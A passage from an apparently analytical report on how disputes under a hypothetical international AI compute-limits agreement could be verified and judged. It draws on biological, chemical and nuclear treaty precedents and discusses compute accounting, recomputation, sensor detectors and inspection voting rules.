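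Cuba also argued that because the pest had already reached Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica, a natural arrival should have begun in eastern Cuba, more than 600 km from the outbreak. But according to the same filing, the insect spreads mainly when people move seedlings, fruit or soil, and a single shipment could have covered that distance.

It was also legally unclear whether the convention applied, because its text clearly covers microbes and toxins but doesn't mention insects. Governments with doubts, including the United States, agreed to hear Cuba's allegation without settling the question.

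### The hearing of August 1997

Cuba requested the meeting on 30 June, and it opened in Geneva on 25 August. The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) lists 81 parties as present. Cuba and the United States each made a statement and then expanded on it. Cuba asked for a way to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that it had already supplied the facts, and the meeting took no action.

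The British chairman, Ian Soutar, told the Voice of America that it was clear the plane had crossed Cuba and insects had infested part of the country, but that the meeting could not establish a causal link between the two. The Voice of America report is in the FAS archive.

The parties disagreed about whether they had finished. Some thought there had been too little time to resolve everything, while others thought that holding the meeting had met their obligation to consult. As a compromise, governments could send Soutar written observations, including from their own experts, and he would report by the end of the year.

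Zanders counts submissions from 12 states, while Tamayo's newspaper article about a study by the arms control specialist Raymond Zilinskas mentions only ten. Eight Western governments found the charge false or unproven, and China and Vietnam said they could draw no definite conclusion. The Western verdicts are weak evidence because most of those governments would have been inclined to believe the United States anyway. The Chinese and Vietnamese responses are stronger evidence because both countries had political reasons to support Cuba and still did not endorse its claim.

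Soutar wrote to all the parties on 15 December, nearly 14 months after the flight. He said that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because of the technical complexity and the passage of time.

Neither side pressed for the most useful tests. Zanders points out that Cuba did not challenge the United States to prove that the plane's equipment could not spread insects. The United States did not ask for an international investigation in Cuba, or for an independent genetic analysis to show where the insects came from. Cuba never took its complaint to the Security Council, and both governments stopped pursuing the matter.

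### Russia's complaint

Russia had been accusing American-funded laboratories in neighbouring countries of weapons work since at least the early 2000s. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it repeatedly made the charge and compiled a dossier that eventually exceeded 300 pages, according to SIPRI (2023). Russia claimed that Ukraine and the United States were conducting military biological research and that Ukrainian scientists had destroyed pathogens to hide the evidence.

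The United States and Ukraine answered that the work was peaceful cooperation on public health and security. The United States had set up its assistance programmes after the Soviet Union broke up, to keep weapons scientists and their materials from those who might misuse them. Zanders found that many documents Russia presented as secret had been on public websites for years, and that the United States had listed the projects in its annual reports under the convention. Scientists at the laboratories had destroyed the pathogens on the advice of the World Health Organization, in case the fighting released them.

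The two sides therefore agreed that the laboratories existed, that they worked with dangerous organisms, and that the United States had paid for some of the work. They disputed the work's purpose. Because the convention permits work with dangerous organisms for peaceful ends, a list of pathogens could not settle the question, just as a count of declared chips can't show whether State B used them for training or inference.

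Russia took its claims to the Security Council three times between March and May. Each time, UN officials replied that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. They suggested the consultations provided for in Article V of the convention. Russia objected that the UN was relying on American and Ukrainian declarations it could not verify. The objection was fair, but the UN's inability to verify the declarations was not evidence of a weapons programme. Russia had also declined an invitation in 2018, when Georgia opened one of the accused laboratories to foreign experts, because such visits have no formal status under the convention.

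### The hearing and vote of 2022

Russia requested a consultative meeting on 29 June 2022. The meeting opened briefly on 26 August and held its substantive discussions from 5 to 9 September. According to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), 89 parties took part in private sessions without summary records, though governments could publish their own papers. Russia presented its questions, Ukraine and the United States answered over two days, and 42 parties then gave their views. The report records that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome.

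Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, presented the outcome as a victory, saying in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2022) that the American delegation had exposed Russia's disinformation. Other governments' statements partly support him. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia’s alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* counts eight states that gave Russia limited support and more than five times as many that rejected its claims. No state besides Russia formally accused the United States or Ukraine of a violation.

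In October Russia turned to Article VI. Its draft resolution would have created a commission to investigate the complaint. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) notes that this would have been the first investigation the Council had ordered under the convention. When the Council voted on 2 November, its official record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), shows two votes in favour (Russia and China), three against (the United States, Britain and France) and ten abstentions. The draft needed nine votes, and even with nine, any of the three opponents could have vetoed it.

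The ten abstentions are hard to interpret as a judgment on Russia's charge. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, writes that the Council's members did not find Russia's evidence convincing. This was true of Norway, whose deputy ambassador, Heimerback (2022), in *SC*, described the dossier as mostly assertions and interpretations, and said Norway had abstained to avoid setting a bad precedent for future complaints made in good faith. India's reasons were procedural. *UNSC resolution invoking Article VI of the BWC* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2022) called for further consultation under the convention and did not plainly reject the charge.

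### What the hearings changed

| | Cuba, 1997 | Russia, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation | One release of insects on a known date | Years of research at several laboratories |
| Time from request to opening | 56 days | 58 days |
| Facts both sides accepted | The flight and the infestation | The laboratories and American funding |
| Main dispute | Whether the plane brought the insects | Whether the research was for weapons |
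| Proposal to investigate | The United States objected | The Security Council did not adopt it |
| Afterwards | Cuba let the matter rest | Russia complained to the Council and lost the vote |

In both disputes, every party could be heard and the accused could answer in full, but nobody at either meeting had the authority to examine the plane or enter a laboratory. Each government brought its own evidence, and the others decided whom to believe.

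Cuba cited a specific incident, with a date, a registration number and a radio recording, while Russia's claims kept changing. Yet the parties used almost the same sentences in both reports, welcoming the two sides' efforts to clarify their positions and noting that the consultation had followed the agreed procedure. A reader can't tell from the reports which accusation was stronger. The parties adopted the 2022 report by consensus, so both the accuser and the accused had to accept its wording. A report adopted this way will probably be neutral whether the accusation is true or false, and reading it should hardly change a third country's mind.

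Each side could also describe the outcome as it liked, because the meeting as a body had made no finding, though many governments had rejected Russia's claims. Russia could therefore go to the Security Council, and the United States could announce that it had disproved the claims. Even the UN General Assembly's annual resolution on the convention recorded only that the meeting had taken place and what each side had presented, according to SIPRI.

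### An AI agreement with a forum but no inspectors

Suppose the reference agreement had the same procedures. State A shows the other parties satellite images of a site drawing 130 MW for 29 days, and State B replies that the chips were running a chatbot. Both accept that the machines were on and dispute only what the chips were computing, but State B holds all the evidence on that. If the parties took the full 60 days to meet, State B could finish more runs before the hearing began.

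The Security Council would be little help if State A and State B were the United States and China, because either could veto an investigation. A smaller accused state could not veto an investigation, but a permanent member might block one on its behalf.

Some people would conclude that a forum without inspectors is useless, or even harmful, because it gives false accusations an official platform. Think Global Health warns that Russia risks tainting Article V by using it to air political grievances. In Tamayo's article, Zilinskas makes a similar complaint about Cuba, saying that false charges at the UN could make biological weapons harder to control.

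The opposite view, that an inconclusive hearing has value because it puts evidence on record, has some merit. Once the United States had explained the mist and the tank, Cuba could compare the explanation with the plane's range and the radio recording. State A could likewise check whether State B's chatbot had enough users to need 130 MW. Soutar narrowed the 1997 dispute to one question, the causal link. The 2022 hearing showed how few governments would support Russia after listening to both sides. Zanders thinks the 1997 meeting managed the conflict well even though it didn't resolve it.

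But much of what the parties heard never became public. The 2022 meeting produced no summary records. Of the two reports from the 1997 consultation, only the procedural one was published, according to Think Global Health. The fullest public evidence about the Cuban case is in the documents Cuba filed at the UN before the hearing. A later investigator with better methods would have little from the hearing itself to work with.

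A forum seems worth having even without inspectors, provided its rules differ from the convention's in three ways. Both sides should have to publish their main evidence, with real secrets removed, and preserve the originals. The chair should be able to list the agreed and disputed facts without the parties' consent. And the forum should be able to commission independent tests of any evidence a party is willing to hand over.

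The last rule could have made a difference in 1997, because Cuba had the insects and a foreign laboratory could have compared them with those from Jamaica or Haiti without anyone inspecting American property. A close match would have made a natural arrival more likely, though it would not have ruled out an attacker who had collected insects there. In the AI dispute, a similar test could compare a published model with State B's account of how it was trained. If State B had not published the model, the forum would depend on State B to provide it.

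## How an accused state can answer

In the biological weapons disputes, the accused governments explained what their plane or laboratories had been doing, and nobody at the hearings had the power to check. State B can offer better evidence than that if it is willing to reveal more. Its options run from the least revealing to the most:

| Answer | What State B reveals | What it can show | What it can't show |
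|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Nothing | State B's official position | Whether the position is true |
| Innocent explanation | The site's purpose | That a lawful use could fit the facts | That this was the actual use |
| Records | Customers, chip numbers, power use | That the explanation fits evidence from elsewhere | That the records are complete and genuine |
| Remote checks | Coded summaries of the work, sensor readings | That declared chips did the declared work | What undeclared chips did |
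| Visit under managed access | The building and its equipment | What is there on the day | What the chips did last month |
| Continuous monitoring | Working patterns over months | That no forbidden run starts at the site from now on | What happened before, or elsewhere |

A denial should hardly change State A's mind, since a guilty government would issue one too. A detailed explanation is more useful because others can test it.

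### Testing the explanation

Suppose State B says that the 130 MW site ran a chatbot with ten million daily users. Reading or producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a third of the cost in training. At the speeds used earlier, the site can do about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so with a model of one trillion parameters its daily capacity is:

3.5 × 10^24 ÷ (2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 trillion tokens

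If each user accounts for 2,000 tokens, the chatbot needs 20 billion, or about 1% of that. Chips work much less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the chatbot would occupy only 12% of the site. State B would have to explain what the rest of the site was doing. It may have had a legitimate use, such as running AI agents that reason for hours on each task, but State B would then need records of those agents.

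Records that State B wrote itself are easy to forge, so the best ones have a counterpart elsewhere, such as a payment in a foreign customer's accounts. State B doesn't have to account for every chip-hour. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator lists what its chips did, lets others verify the list, and shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. The 130 MW site would need all its H100s for the full 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If State B can reliably account for half of the chip-hours, the other half could have done only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a run would have stayed below the limit unless other sites shared it.

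### Rerunning a sample of the work

The most convincing way to verify such a list is recomputation, which means repeating part of the recorded work and seeing whether the result is the same. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes a system that would work roughly like this:

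1. While the chips work, devices on the data centre's network cables calculate hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to State A.
2. State B keeps the original data and a list of what each part contains.
3. Later, State A chooses some of the hashes at random.
4. State B feeds the matching data into an isolated group of machines inside its own data centre, which check that the data produce the same hashes.
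5. The machines rerun that part of the work.
6. They compare the new result with the recorded one, and only a minimal verdict leaves the building.

State B commits itself at the first step, before it knows which parts State A will choose, so it can't write a false history to fit them. Neither state would trust the other's machines to do the rerun, so Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. The clusters receive the same data, and their outputs must match before anything leaves. The chips that repeat the work never receive the recorded answer, so they can't copy it.

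Inspectors need few samples to check the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sampling formula that applied to the replica servers. If 5% of the segments are false, 60 independent samples have a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. This also helps an innocent State B. If each segment covers the same amount of chip time and all 60 samples from the suspicious 29 days match, State B has probably falsified less than 5% of the record. That leaves room for a hidden run of up to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP at the site, a twentieth of the limit.

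The number of samples inspectors need depends on where they look. Suppose they sample from a whole year of work by all of State B's two million declared chips. A forbidden run on 100,000 of those chips for 29 days uses only 0.4% of that chip time. Sixty samples would catch it about 21% of the time, and inspectors would need about 750 to reach 95%. If they can use satellite images to identify the right building and month, almost every segment there is false, and one or two samples may be enough.

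A mismatch does not prove cheating. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *OVIG* (2026) notes that this makes exact repetition difficult in training systems built for speed. If 0.1% of honest segments failed to match for technical reasons, 750 samples would produce at least one mismatch 53% of the time. Cankaya treats missing data, or data that don't match their hash, as an outright failure by State B, but he treats a rerun that gives a different result only as grounds for investigation. He doesn't specify how that investigation would proceed, so the parties would have to agree on the procedure beforehand.

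Training is harder to rerun than inference. Inspectors can repeat a chatbot's reply using only the fixed model and the conversation, but to repeat a segment of training they need the state of the model when the segment began, which the operator must have saved. For a model with a trillion parameters, each saved copy takes about 14 terabytes, because training keeps several extra numbers for each parameter. If State B saves a copy every hour for 29 days, it needs about 10 petabytes of storage, or a few hundred large hard drives. But inspectors with 1,000 chips would need 250 days to repeat 60 of these hour-long segments, which originally ran on 100,000 chips. If State B saves a copy every minute instead, inspectors can repeat 60 one-minute segments in about four days, but the storage rises to 580 petabytes.

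Researchers are looking for more efficient ways to do this. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses sealed measurements from each step of training to spread its samples across different kinds of step. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a quick fingerprint of the model at every update and replay a random few updates as training proceeds, so the operator can discard most of the saved states. This slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 on a model with two billion parameters. They designed the method to let scientists trust each other's results. Their practical version assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter a disguised program running on its own computer, which is hard to rely on when the trainer is a government with an intelligence service.

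None of these methods can find a chip that State B has never declared, and Cankaya and colleagues place that problem outside their scope. Their cable devices sit at the edge of the data centre, where they would not directly prevent a hidden run. They should make it hard to send the finished model out, but only if guards make sure there are no other cables.

### How ready the checks are

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have demonstrated recomputation on a frontier training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that methods that log and replay training still need research and development. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, reports that proving which model is answering users' requests already looks feasible, but it lists evidence about training, including how much computation a developer used, as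 future work.

The same account describes two alternatives. Zero-knowledge proofs would let State B prove mathematically that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. Producing these proofs has taken many orders of magnitude longer than the computation itself, though the gap is narrowing. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, certifies which software a chip is running. But both states would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and current versions don't suit the largest models.

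Engineers have started to build these checks. The hardware company Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is making a pilot recomputation system on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both projects are far smaller in scale than a building with 100,000 chips, but these methods need hostile testing more than anything else.

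Sensors may be ready sooner. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector on the declared work and had it flag everything else, whereas the detectors described earlier had to recognise training. Using the current drawn by one H200, Kimpson's detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Because it needs no examples of cheating, State B can't evade it just by disguising training in a new way.

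The detector's weak point is the recording of honest work it learns from, because inspectors have to make that recording on State B's own chips. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the detector missed every instance of one kind of hidden training, and no extra alarms revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to control the chip while they record. The experiment also used only one chip and a tiny model, and it did not test the detector against an opponent who adapted to it.

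For now, State B could offer logs, a chip count, cameras and a visit. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful partly because more access can often make up for missing technology. A cruder option is for State B to volunteer to switch off its chips while the dispute lasts. The draft by Scher and colleagues already requires operators to do this with chips whose use nobody can verify well enough. Switching them off would reveal very little and would stop any run in progress, but at $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 H100s idle would cost about $4.8 million a day. It also wouldn't clear State B of accusations about earlier training.

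### Would an innocent state open its doors?

If State B refuses a visit, State A's ministers will probably say that an innocent state would have nothing to hide. This argument is good only if a visit could clear State B, would have few drawbacks for it and is within its government's power to allow. A guilty state would also have to be much more likely to refuse than an innocent one.

Iraq is the best-known case in which access did not clear the accused. It had chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and later said it had destroyed them that summer, secretly and with few records. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave it a final opportunity to disarm. Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages and let inspectors return. In less than four months they carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles, but they could not confirm what had happened to the old weapons,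 including 8,500 litres of anthrax that Iraq said it had produced and destroyed. Iraq suggested testing the soil where it had poured the material away, but the inspectors doubted that tests so many years later could establish how much had been poured there.

Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, warned the Security Council in February 2003 not to conclude that the missing weapons existed, though he couldn't rule it out. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March. American-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production.

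Iraq had given others reason to distrust it. It hid a biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995, and the investigators thought Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to remain unsure about his weapons. Still, by 2002 Iraq could not have proved its innocence even with full cooperation, because it had destroyed the weapons without witnesses. State B would be in the same position if it had scrapped 20,000 chips, kept no broken boards and then had to show that the chips weren't in a warehouse somewhere.

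Access can also do serious harm to an innocent state. In his War on the Rocks article, Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument about why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival to know it is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. If the least access that would reassure State A is more than State B can safely allow, no level of inspection is acceptable to both, even if both want the agreement and neither is cheating. The problem is worst when outside monitoring isn't enough and the same building houses both permitted and forbidden work, as a data centre would. Daley thinks inspectors checking one run could learn which sites support national security work, where State B's computing bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

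Such fears are reasonable. Newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the earlier UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the country's security services.

Harack (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Cankaya's system is an attempt at this that releases little more than a verdict. If it worked, less access would be enough to reassure State A, and an agreement that Coe and Vaynman's argument rules out could become possible. But Daley points out that State B must also worry about what State A's analysts could infer in the future from data State B hands over today. With today's tools, Coe and Vaynman's argument seems stronger.

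State B's government may not be free to let inspectors in either. The site could belong to a foreign cloud company whose contracts protect its customers' data, and State B might need to pass a new law before inspectors could enter.

State A also cannot count on a guilty state to refuse a visit. The guilty state could finish the run, delete the logs and then invite visitors to see the chips serving a chatbot. Visitors would see only what is there at the time. Russia's 2019 display of a disputed missile had the same weakness, because nobody could measure the missile's range from it.

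A refusal can still be evidence of a hidden run, and its strength depends on what State A asked for. Suppose State A puts the chance of a hidden run at 14% and demands full access. If 90% of guilty states and 50% of innocent ones would refuse, the likelihood ratio is 1.8, and a refusal raises the chance to about 23%. If State A instead asks for a check that reveals only a pass or a fail, and 90% of guilty states but only 10% of innocent ones would refuse, the ratio is 9, and a refusal raises the chance to about 59%. State A therefore has a selfish reason to ask for the least intrusive check that would answer its question.

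Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could either presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate or make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The second approach seems fairer, because the other parties can penalise State B for something it certainly did without claiming to know what is in the building.

### Measuring together

When a dispute is about how to interpret instrument readings, the two sides may learn more from a joint measurement than from an inspection. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotonnes. The treaty was still not in force in the 1980s, but both governments had said they would respect the limit, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding it. Everyone agreed on where the Soviet tests had taken place, and the dispute was about how large they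 were.

American analysts estimated the size from the magnitude of the seismic waves, and the tests whose true yield they knew best had taken place in Nevada. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock beneath the main Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger from a distance than an American one of the same yield. Suppose the difference was 0.35 of a magnitude unit, and magnitude rises by 0.75 when the yield increases tenfold. Someone who applied the Nevada formula to a legal Soviet test at the limit would get:

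150 × 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 440 kilotonnes

Analysts knew about the difference and corrected for it, but they disagreed about how large the correction should be.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviets preferred distant seismometers. In this Joint Verification Experiment, they used both methods on both explosions and exchanged data on earlier tests. In 1990 they signed new verification rules that provided for both methods, and the treaty entered into force that December.

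The experiment was one of several reasons. The CIA had already lowered its estimates of Soviet yields in 1986, and relations between the two governments were improving quickly. The experiment gave both sides an explosion of known yield to calibrate against, which also helped them reinterpret recordings of older tests.

An AI version could measure how many operations State B's data centres get from a given amount of electricity. Each state would host a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which takes 10,000 H100s about three days. Both would know the exact number of operations from the code and data, and both would measure the power use, the heat and the current at the chips. They would then repeat the measurements for ordinary inference. A joint run could considerably narrow the estimates in the electricity example, which differ by more than a factor of ten, and State A could apply the result to satellite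 images it already has. Inspectors could also make the recordings of honest work that Kimpson's detector needs.

State B could cheat in the joint run by deliberately running its chips slowly. If they ran at 20% of their rated speed during the joint run and 40% during a secret run, State A would later estimate a secret run of 10^26 FLOP at 5 × 10^25. Engineers from both sides should therefore tune the software together until neither can make it faster. Even then, a joint run would help only with a site that State A already knows about.

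### How long the evidence lasts

State B's ability to clear itself, and State A's ability to catch it, also depend on what still exists when somebody asks:

| Evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Xenon-133, a gas from nuclear explosions | Half decays every 5 days |
| Argon-37, another such gas | Half decays every 35 days |
| Heat from a data centre | Hours after the machines stop |
| Contents of a chip's working memory | Usually seconds to minutes without power |
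| Job logs and saved models | Until somebody deletes them |
| Hashes already sent to State A | As long as State A keeps them |
| A published model | Indefinitely, once others have copied it |

Radioactive gas decays at a rate nobody can change. After 60 days, about 30% of the argon remains and less than a thousandth of the xenon. Computing records don't decay, but the accused can easily destroy them. If State B were guilty, it could delete its logs before its first reply was due. But an innocent operator may also have deleted the same logs months earlier to save space.

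Hashes sent in advance remove much of this ambiguity. State B can still delete the underlying data, but State A still has proof that the data existed, and under Cankaya's system, missing data count as a failure. However, the reference agreement requires monitoring only for declared runs, so State B may never have sent hashes for the suspected site, and it can't create them after an accusation. An innocent state that expects suspicion has good reason to start sending them voluntarily.

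Old computing evidence can also become more informative. DeepSeek's V3 had been public for almost two years when an analyst found traces in it of the chips that had generated its starting numbers. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to re-examine old records with newer software, so that a cheat has to worry about methods nobody has invented yet. But State B would then have to store sensitive data for years, and a spy might reach it. The parties would have to agree on when State B may delete the data.

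## Inspections on request and who decides

If State B's answer doesn't satisfy State A, the next step is a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at another party's request. Treaties often let a council of governments decide whether the inspectors should go and what their report means, but the voting rules differ greatly from treaty to treaty.

### Starting an inspection or stopping one

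The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to vote for an inspection. The Council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, so 22 governments that don't want to take sides can block an inspection.

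The chemical weapons treaty works the other way round. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all the council's members vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they think the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The accuser and the accused can't take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, the inspection goes ahead as long as at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote against it.

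Diplomats call these the green-light and red-light procedures. *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013) describes the 30 votes as a compromise between test-ban negotiators who wanted a two-thirds majority for starting an inspection and those who wanted a simple majority. The green-light procedure applies only to starting an inspection. After 25 days the inspectors report on their progress, and they continue, with more intrusive methods if necessary, unless 26 members vote to end the inspection.

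A green-light rule favours the accused, especially a large country whose trading partners would rather abstain than offend it. A red-light rule favours the accuser, who needs hardly any support. When the Security Council voted on Russia's proposed investigation in 2022, only two members voted for it and three against. Under a rule like the one for chemical weapons, the investigation would have gone ahead, even though few governments believed the charge. That is tolerable if an inspection does little harm to an innocent state, but much less so if it exposes secrets.

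Both procedures are slow compared with a training run. Test-ban inspectors have up to 72 hours after they arrive in the country to start work, so nine days could pass between the request and the start of the inspection. In that time, a 130 MW site could do 31% of a 10^26 FLOP run with H100s, or 93% with Google's projected 2028 chips. The chemical treaty requires only 12 hours' notice before inspectors land, but its verification annex then gives the host up to 108 hours to let them into the site.

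### Why nobody has requested a chemical inspection

The chemical weapons treaty has been in force since 1997, and no state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. In *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, Gade (2013), who was a chief inspector at the OPCW, credits mutual trust between the members. That explanation is hard to accept because, in the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, and Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. Neither accuser asked for an inspection, and no state appears to have requested one after the later chemical attacks in Syria.

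The voting rule can't explain the lack of a request either. Russia could veto Security Council resolutions about Syria, but to stop an inspection in the OPCW's council it would have needed the votes of 30 other governments. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross, who asked why the United States didn't request an inspection if it knew enough about Syria's chemical weapons facilities to bomb them in April 2018.

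The United States may have had several reasons not to request an inspection. A request would have shown Syria what American intelligence knew. The inspectors would have worked in a war zone, depending on the accused government for their safety. Syria could have moved the chemicals before they arrived, and if they had found nothing, many people would have treated the result as an acquittal. An accuser faces all of these problems, however few votes it needs.

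Governments also had alternatives to challenge inspections. Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, describes a series of teams that the OPCW and the UN created to investigate attacks in Syria after they happened. She suggests that the lack of precedent for challenge inspections may have led the Syrian government to think it could keep chemical weapons without much risk, and she urges the treaty's members to set one. Setting a precedent becomes harder the longer they wait, because the first request in nearly 30 years would be a diplomatic event in itself.

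This suggests that inspections under the reference agreement should be frequent from the start. If inspectors routinely visited a few of each party's data centres every year, a visit at State A's request would attract less attention.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

IAEA inspectors can request a special inspection when their routine visits leave important questions open. In 1992 North Korea told them that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. Separated plutonium produces americium at a known rate, so the inspectors could use the americium in their own samples to estimate how long ago the plutonium had been separated. The samples pointed to several occasions over about three years rather than one, which meant that North Korea might have more plutonium than it had declared.

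American satellite images also showed two sites that seemed to contain undeclared nuclear waste. Samples of the waste could have helped establish how much plutonium there was. North Korea said the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme.

Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection in North Korea on 9 February 1993. The agency's Board of Governors saw the satellite images and backed him on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty.

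The Board found that North Korea had failed to meet its inspection obligations and that the agency could not verify that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, without claiming to know how much plutonium the country had. The Board could establish this quickly because nobody disputed the refusal. State A's case would be similarly simple if the reference agreement made refusing an inspection a violation by itself.

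But even after the finding, the inspections of the sites never took place. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, and a 1994 deal with the United States put off the inspections for years. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Syria's destroyed building, 2007–2011

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert. Syria removed the rubble and put up a new building in its place. In April 2008 the United States released photographs and said the destroyed building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help.

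Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said had come from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA thought this unlikely. Syria then refused to let the inspectors return or visit three other sites that might have been connected. The agency never used its power to request a special inspection. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and on 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance, more than three and a half years after the bombing.

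Seventeen of the Board's 35 members voted for the finding, six voted against, including Russia and China, and eleven abstained. The resolution passed because the Board counts only the votes that members cast. Under other treaties' rules, scaled to a board of 35, the same votes would have had different results:

| Rule | Votes needed on a board of 35 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast (IAEA) | More for than against | Passes |
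| Majority of all members | 18 for | Fails |
| Test-ban treaty's rule for inspections | 21 for | Fails |
| Chemical weapons treaty's rule for inspections | 27 against, to stop it | Goes ahead |

Some of the eleven might have voted differently if they had known that abstaining would defeat the resolution. Still, how a treaty counts abstentions can affect the outcome as much as the evidence does.

The Security Council took no action on the referral. Later evidence has supported the IAEA's conclusion. Israel admitted the attack in 2018, and in 2025 the agency reported processed uranium in samples from one of the related sites. But Israel had made its own judgement and acted on it before any inspector knew about the building, and the bombing and clean-up destroyed most of the evidence that could have settled the question.

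### Six possible judges

An AI agreement could give the final decision to any of six bodies:

| Judge | Access to evidence | Independence | Speed | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical secretariat | Best, if the host admits its inspectors | Fairly high | Days for data, months or years for an investigation | Usually none |
| Expert panel | Whatever others hand over | Depends on who picks the members | Weeks or months | None, unless the parties agree beforehand |
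| Political council | The secretariat's reports and members' own intelligence | Low | Days to years | Some, such as suspending a party's rights |
| Court or arbitrators | What the two sides submit, sometimes with its own experts | High | Usually years for a court, less for arbitrators | Strong, over states that have accepted its jurisdiction |
| Security Council | Members' intelligence and any UN inspectors | Low, with five vetoes | Hours, or never | Strongest, including sanctions and force |
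| Each state for itself | Its own satellites and spies | None | Immediate | None over others, but it can act alone |

The arms control treaties mostly separate fact-finding from judgement. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the OPCW's secretariat supplies verified facts and governments decide what they mean. The treaty is vague about which governments decide. Some negotiators insisted that each state should judge for itself, while others expected the council to do it. Trapp infers that the council can make this judgement, partly because it needs only a two-thirds vote, not consensus.

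The test-ban treaty gives its secretariat even less authority. According to Tabassi and colleagues, neither the secretariat nor its data centre may judge what kind of event the instruments recorded. Some governments worried that they lacked the experts to interpret the data themselves, so the negotiators added standard criteria for screening events and a right to technical help. A small state would have the same difficulty interpreting power readings from an AI data centre.

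In practice, a detailed factual report can leave governments little to decide. In 2020 the OPCW's team blamed Syria's air force for the sarin attacks on Ltamenah, the first time the secretariat had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons, according to *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had, and Syria missed the deadline, as Masterson notes. The members suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks.

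An expert panel can be faster. The CIA's outside experts reported 80 days after the Kara Sea tremor, but they had access to American secrets that a government might not show to an international panel.

Under the test-ban treaty, the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both sides agree. The Executive Council can also ask the court for an advisory opinion on a legal question, if the UN General Assembly permits it. Courts are well suited to interpreting the rules but badly placed to find out how a data center was recently used. Arbitrators could decide without a site visit whether pre-training and later reinforcement learning count as one run or two, preferably before anyone accuses State B.

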